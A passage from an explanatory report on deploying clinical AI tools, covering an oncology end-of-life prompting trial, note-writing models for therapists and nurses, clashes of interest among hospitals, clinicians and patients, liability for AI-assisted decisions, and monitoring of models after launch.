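| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

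The increase in conversations is convincing, partly because all the clinicians had already been trained to have them and had received weekly emails comparing them with their peers for about a year. The lists and text messages were new. The trial could not separate their effects, so it is unclear how much the predictions added to the reminders. Once the prompts began, about 60 percent of the conversations were with patients the model had not flagged as high-risk, which suggests that the clinicians' habits changed too.

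The fall in late drug treatment is less certain. It is based on only 24 treated patients in the comparison group, and among the high-risk patients who died, the rate fell from 8.3 to 7.2 percent (P = 0.06). The last three outcomes in the table did not change significantly. Even with the prompts, more than six in seven visits by high-risk patients had no recorded conversation.

### When staff adapt to the software

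Staff sometimes have to change their work so that the software can function. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) studied a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario that wanted to use language models to turn therapists' brief jottings into formal notes. Ten therapists tried Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks, then a custom model for three more. The researchers interviewed them before and after, along with ten colleagues who had not taken part.

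Therapists wrote in very different ways, and some did not trust the results or get the format they expected, even though the task had seemed ideal for a language model. The developers had trained the custom model on thousands of real formal notes, but they lacked the matching jottings and generated artificial ones. A real therapist's jottings may be a few words that only the therapist understands. Longer jottings would help the model but take the therapist's attention away from the child during the session. Kupferschmidt and colleagues conclude that clinicians and AI systems have to adapt to each other. They also found that the paperwork burden came from several types of document, so even a perfect note-writer would have removed only part of it.

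Goettl describes a similar demand on hospital nurses. Software that writes notes by listening to the room can record only what people say, so nurses have to learn to describe their work aloud. In a child's room, the software also has to distinguish the patient from the family. Patients might welcome hearing what the nurse is doing and why, but nurses would be changing how they care for patients to suit the record, and someone should ask whether patients benefit.

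### Should a tool ever disturb practice?

Goettl worries that companies give nurses clinical tools built without their involvement, which add work without solving a problem that nurses have. On this view, developers should start from existing practice, because staff organise their day around constraints that outsiders cannot see. The evidence from Pinggu supports this. Doctors there skipped Brilliant Doctor's 50 questions because the waiting room was full, and the clinic had no CT scanner, which training could not fix.

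The opposing view is that existing practice includes mistakes, and a tool that leaves it unchanged cannot correct them. In the oncology clinics, a system that perfectly matched how the oncologists worked would have left most high-risk patients without a conversation. PreA, the Chinese chatbot, got worse when its developers trained it to resemble local consultations, because it copied the doctors' omissions. Schönfelder and colleagues strongly favour involving staff, but they also list automating current care without rethinking it as a risk.

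The two sides are partly talking about different things. A tool can fit the way clinicians spend their time and still challenge their decisions. For example, the oncology messages arrived before the visit, covered only a few patients and let the doctor decline, but they questioned the doctor's judgement of who was near death. Brilliant Doctor, by contrast, took up the doctor's time with advice that often changed nothing.

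Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Outside experts can misjudge a clinician whose good reason for a decision is missing from the record. Some of Penda's clinicians had such reasons when they rejected alerts. Clinicians can also defend a bad habit as local knowledge. When researchers can measure patients' outcomes, those outcomes are the best way to settle such disagreements, but people may disagree about which outcomes matter.

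### When hospital, nurse, doctor and patient disagree

A hospital may want fewer deaths, while a patient wants to avoid intensive care. Medical Xpress' *Electronic pneumonia decision support helps reduce mortality by 38% in community hospitals* (2022) gives the example of an elderly patient with advanced cancer for whom ePNa recommends intensive care. A clinician who knows the patient might rightly refuse. The New Jersey hospitals wrote a similar exception into their software, which does not send team alerts for patients receiving comfort care, meaning care that aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life (HIT Consultant, 2026). This protects patients whose wishes are on record, but a patient who has the same wishes and has never discussed them with a doctor could still get an unwanted emergency visit.

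In the oncology study, Manz and colleagues describe treatment in the last two weeks of life as low-value care, and suggest that clinics whose payments depend on performance may find such prompts useful. Many patients would probably also prefer to avoid a drug that makes them ill and has little chance of helping. But some want to keep trying, and the study did not measure patients' quality of life or whether their care matched their wishes. Its figures could be the same whether doctors use the conversation to learn what the patient wants, which can benefit both patient and clinic, or to steer the patient away from treatment.

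*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports a later trial in which prompting patients as well as clinicians led to only a marginal increase in recorded conversations among 4,450 patients. Still, prompting patients gives them a chance to raise the subject without waiting for a doctor to decide that it is time.

Nurses and managers can also disagree about a change that helps patients. Sending alerts straight to a response team spares the bedside nurse an interruption, but gives the team about 50% more activations among high-risk patients. Unless the hospital adds staff, the team has to take that time from other work. Comparing clinicians with their peers helped both Penda and the oncology clinics change behaviour, but it also lets managers monitor staff. A doctor might then document a conversation to improve a ranking, whether or not the patient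 was ready for it.

### Who carries the blame

Doctors usually remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. RWJBarnabas worked with its lawyers on guidelines stating that AI tools support physicians' judgement and do not replace it. Such a rule lets doctors reject bad advice, but it also makes it easy to blame them afterwards, whether for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

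Blaming a doctor for missing an AI tool's error is fair only if the doctor had a realistic chance of spotting it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, argues that putting a human in charge is not enough when clinicians cannot reliably detect mistakes, have no time to question the output or receive too many recommendations. A nurse who dismisses a correct alert after nine false ones has made an error, but the person who set the alert threshold made that error likely.

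Automatic calls can create new confusion about responsibility. Suppose a patient collapses after their score stays at 58, just below the New Jersey threshold. The response team received no message, and the bedside nurse may have assumed it would get one if the patient were in danger. A hospital that introduces automatic alerts therefore has to make clear that nurses should still call when they are worried, and should itself accept responsibility for patients whom its threshold misses.

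### After the launch

Thresholds and models also need checking once a system is in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it, because patients, treatments, equipment and coding practices change. Clinicians are often the first to notice these changes, and they need someone to report them to.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, but this goes further than the finding, because the sample is small and a hospital may oversee a system without describing this in a paper. The developers of TREWS, for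 example, kept in touch with clinicians at staff meetings. Such informal contact can end when a developer leaves or a hospital buys its software from a distant vendor.

Hospitals also have limited guidance on how to do the checking. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on monitoring methods as sparse and varied. The Austrian delirium tool shows why clinicians need to be involved. Of the 189 patients whom Franceschini and colleagues counted as having delirium, only eight had a diagnosis code for it. The researchers found the others in discharge letters, nursing diagnoses, psychiatric notes and records of earlier stays. An automated check that relied on codes would have classed nearly all of the tool's correct warnings as false alarms, and a hospital might have switched the tool off. A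 nurse on the ward could have explained that staff seldom enter the code.
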